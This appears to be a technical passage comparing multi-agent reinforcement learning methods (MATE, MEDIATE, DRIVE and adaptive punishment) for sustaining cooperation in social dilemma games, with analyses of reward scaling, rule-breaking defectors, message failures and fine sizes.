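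If every payoff is ten times as large, the dilemma is the same but x has to exceed 2, so a token worth 1 no longer works. If payoffs shrink, the tokens can become worth more than the game's own rewards. Phan and colleagues tried five token sizes from 0.25 to 4. In four-player Coins, where a coin is worth 1, only a token of 1 produced high cooperation. With larger tokens, one agent often bribed the rest to stay away and collected the coins itself. In a 12-player apple harvest, tokens from 0.5 to 2 worked well. With tokens of 4, most agents gained more by exchanging tokens than by picking apples.

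The payoff calculation is probably too favourable to MATE, because it assumes that two defectors never thank each other. Agents compare their situation with what they expect, and a pair that has long defected expects nothing better, so the check can't distinguish steady defection from steady cooperation. The experiments are therefore better evidence for MATE than the calculation. In 20 runs per game, MATE matched LIO in the prisoner's dilemma and did better than LIO in Coins. In the 12-player harvest, LIO and selfish learners improved and then declined, while MATE agents kept cooperating. A simpler version of MATE, which compared the latest reward with the agent's past average, ended in mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma.

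*MEDIATE* (2024) extends MATE so that designers don't have to choose the token in advance. *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (2026) compared the two in a prisoner's dilemma between agents using a quantum form of Q-learning. MATE's fixed token of 1 led to mutual cooperation in over 87% of cases. The MEDIATE agents settled on tokens of about 0.7 and cooperated in 73% to 83% of cases, so setting the token automatically seems to have reduced cooperation slightly.

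### Comparing rewards instead of sending tokens

DRIVE, the method of Altmann and colleagues, replaces the fixed token with a difference in reward. An agent i whose situation is at least as good as expected sends its latest reward u_i to its neighbours. Neighbour j replies with

Δ = ū_j − u_i

where ū_j is j's average reward so far in the current training epoch. Agent i adds the lowest reply it receives to its own reward, and j subtracts the lowest difference it has calculated. An agent that sends a request and receives none therefore learns from the average reward of its worst-off neighbour.

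Suppose A exploits B in every round of the first section's prisoner's dilemma. A reports 1.2, and B, whose average is −0.2, replies with the difference, −1.4. A then learns from −0.2 and B from 1.2, so they have swapped payoffs. If all rewards double, the difference doubles too, without anyone having to adjust a token.

Because the replies use averages, DRIVE tolerates occasional mistakes. If B has always had a cooperative partner, its average is close to 1, so A's first defection earns A about 1, the same as cooperating. An accidental defection therefore barely lowers A's reward and isn't likely to start a series of penalties. But a defector receives the full penalty only after sustained exploitation. If A exploits B in half of the rounds and both cooperate in the rest, B's average is 0.4, which is also what A gets for a defection. Altmann and colleagues' proof that cooperation is dominant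 assumes the victim's average has already fallen to −0.2.

Altmann and colleagues changed the scale of rewards during training in four ways. They raised it gradually to five times its original size, shrank it to about 2%, multiplied it by ten and then raised it in steps, or made it swing up and down while fading. DRIVE kept cooperation high under the first three. Under the fourth, cooperation dipped whenever the rewards almost vanished, but soon recovered. MATE withstood only the gradual increase, and only in the harvest game. Its token size of 1 was the minimum needed in this test's prisoner's dilemma, so any increase in rewards made it too small. LIO held up in four-player Coins but did worse in the other games.

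These tests changed every agent's rewards in the same way. If only one agent's rewards grew tenfold, its honest reports would make it look like an exploiter, and DRIVE would penalize it.

### Defectors that leave out a step

MATE and DRIVE both penalize a defector through the replies to its requests, so a defector can avoid the penalty by sending no requests or ignoring the replies. The table shows the reward each player learns from when one keeps defecting and the other cooperates, using the first section's payoffs and a MATE token of 0.5.

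| The defector | MATE: defector | MATE: cooperator | DRIVE: defector | DRIVE: cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the rules | 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Sends no requests | 1.2 | −0.2 | 1.2 | −0.2 |
| Ignores the replies | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Against a defector that sends no requests, the cooperator's training reward is −0.2. It would get 0 by defecting, so ordinary learning leads it to stop cooperating. A defector that sends requests but ignores the replies is worse, because its requests keep the cooperator's training reward above 0. The cooperator then keeps cooperating even though it earns only −0.2 in the game. The tokens don't reduce the defector's reward, since MATE isn't budget balanced. DRIVE is balanced between two agents that follow the rules, but not in larger groups. For example, when a defector exploits three cooperators, it loses 1.4 and each cooperator gains 1.4.

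In Altmann and colleagues' two-player analysis, a defector that withholds requests keeps its full 1.2, although they argue that withholding requests brings no stable advantage because the agent gives up the benefits of the exchange. They concede that no scheme based on what agents report about themselves can punish an agent that always defects and never sends requests. A single neighbour can also impose a large penalty on an honest agent by replying with a made-up, very low average. They analysed these cases in theory but didn't test them experimentally.

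Phan and colleagues tested MATE with one agent that broke the rules. In four-player Coins, cooperation fell most when that agent took no part in the exchange, and less when it only withheld requests or only ignored replies. In all three cases the group still did better than selfish learners. In the 12-player harvest, one such agent made no difference. Phan and colleagues measured only the whole group's performance, so their results don't show whether the agent gained by breaking the rules.

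They also made messages fail at random, with separate chances of failure at sending and receiving. At a failure rate of 40%, only 36% of requests arrive and 13% of exchanges complete both steps. Cooperation in the harvest persisted at that rate but dropped sharply at 80%. In Coins it began to fall at 10%, but even at 80%, at least half of the coins that MATE agents collected were their own colour, compared with a quarter by chance. A lost message seems to count as no token rather than as a refusal, which may be why failures didn't lead to general defection.

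Mistaken refusals would probably do more damage, because an agent learns from the lowest reply. If each neighbour wrongly refuses 5% of the time, an agent with three neighbours gets at least one mistaken refusal in 14% of its exchanges. With eleven neighbours, the share rises to 43%. But MATE keeps no record of refusals, and an agent bases its next request on its game reward, so a mistaken refusal lowers one reward without directly causing another refusal.

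### Fines that match the harm

An agent can also fine a defector, which is a way to put pressure on free-riders that never relied on gifts. The adaptive punishment method of Tang and colleagues sets each fine according to how harmful an action seems. Its estimate of which actions would hurt it most takes the form of a probability for each action. If an action's probability is above what it would be if all actions were equally likely, the agent treats it as defection and imposes a fraction of the maximum fine:

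w = (probability of the action) ÷ (highest probability of any action)

In a public goods game with partial contributions, an agent that contributed nothing faced the full fine. The fine was 79% and 70% of the maximum for two small contributions, and zero for a full contribution. In a modified stag hunt, the fine was 36% of the maximum for ordinary hare hunting and 100% for a more harmful form of it. Because the scale is relative, the most harmful action available always draws the full fine, even if it does little harm. LASE's formula similarly doesn't account for how much a helpful action was worth.

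Tang and colleagues calculated how large fines have to be in a five-player public goods game, where contributing 1 returns 0.6 to every player. A contributor loses 0.4, so if all four others fine a defector, each fine has to exceed 0.1. In training, fines of 0.3 or more produced full cooperation at every punishment cost they tried, up to 1.4. Fines of 0.2 worked only when the punishment cost was 0.4 or less.

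Their other tests of this game used a fine of 0.7, which also cost the punisher 0.7. One punisher is then enough to make contributing worthwhile. If the defector starts contributing, the punisher gains 0.6 a round and recovers the 0.7 after two rounds. The other three players gain just as much without paying for the fine, so each would prefer to leave punishment to someone else. Agents don't hold back from punishing in the experiments because a fixed rule decides when to fine.

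The method also worked in Foraging, a game with 12 agents. Some of them can take forbidden berries worth 4, which permanently reduces the value of ordinary berries from 3 to 1. The punishing agents learned to leave the forbidden berries alone. D3C agents did well in the other games but earned less than selfish learners in this one.

To avoid wasting fines on a persistent defector, the agent divides time into windows and fines defections with a probability of 1 minus the fraction of earlier windows in which fines failed. By this formula, a constant defector is always fined in the first three windows, then with a probability of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Over 100 windows, it is fined for only about 7% of its defections. Groups made up only of punishing agents scored almost the same in Coins with this adjustment (24.63) as when they fined every defection (24.62). Judging harm correctly mattered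 far more, since the score fell to 0.01 when Tang and colleagues replaced the trained judgment with a random one.

A single wrongful fine reduces both agents' reward but shouldn't lead to retaliation, because the agents judge only moves in the game and a fine isn't one. If a cooperator defects by mistake at a steady rate, the others gradually stop fining it, because it looks like a defector that fines can't change.
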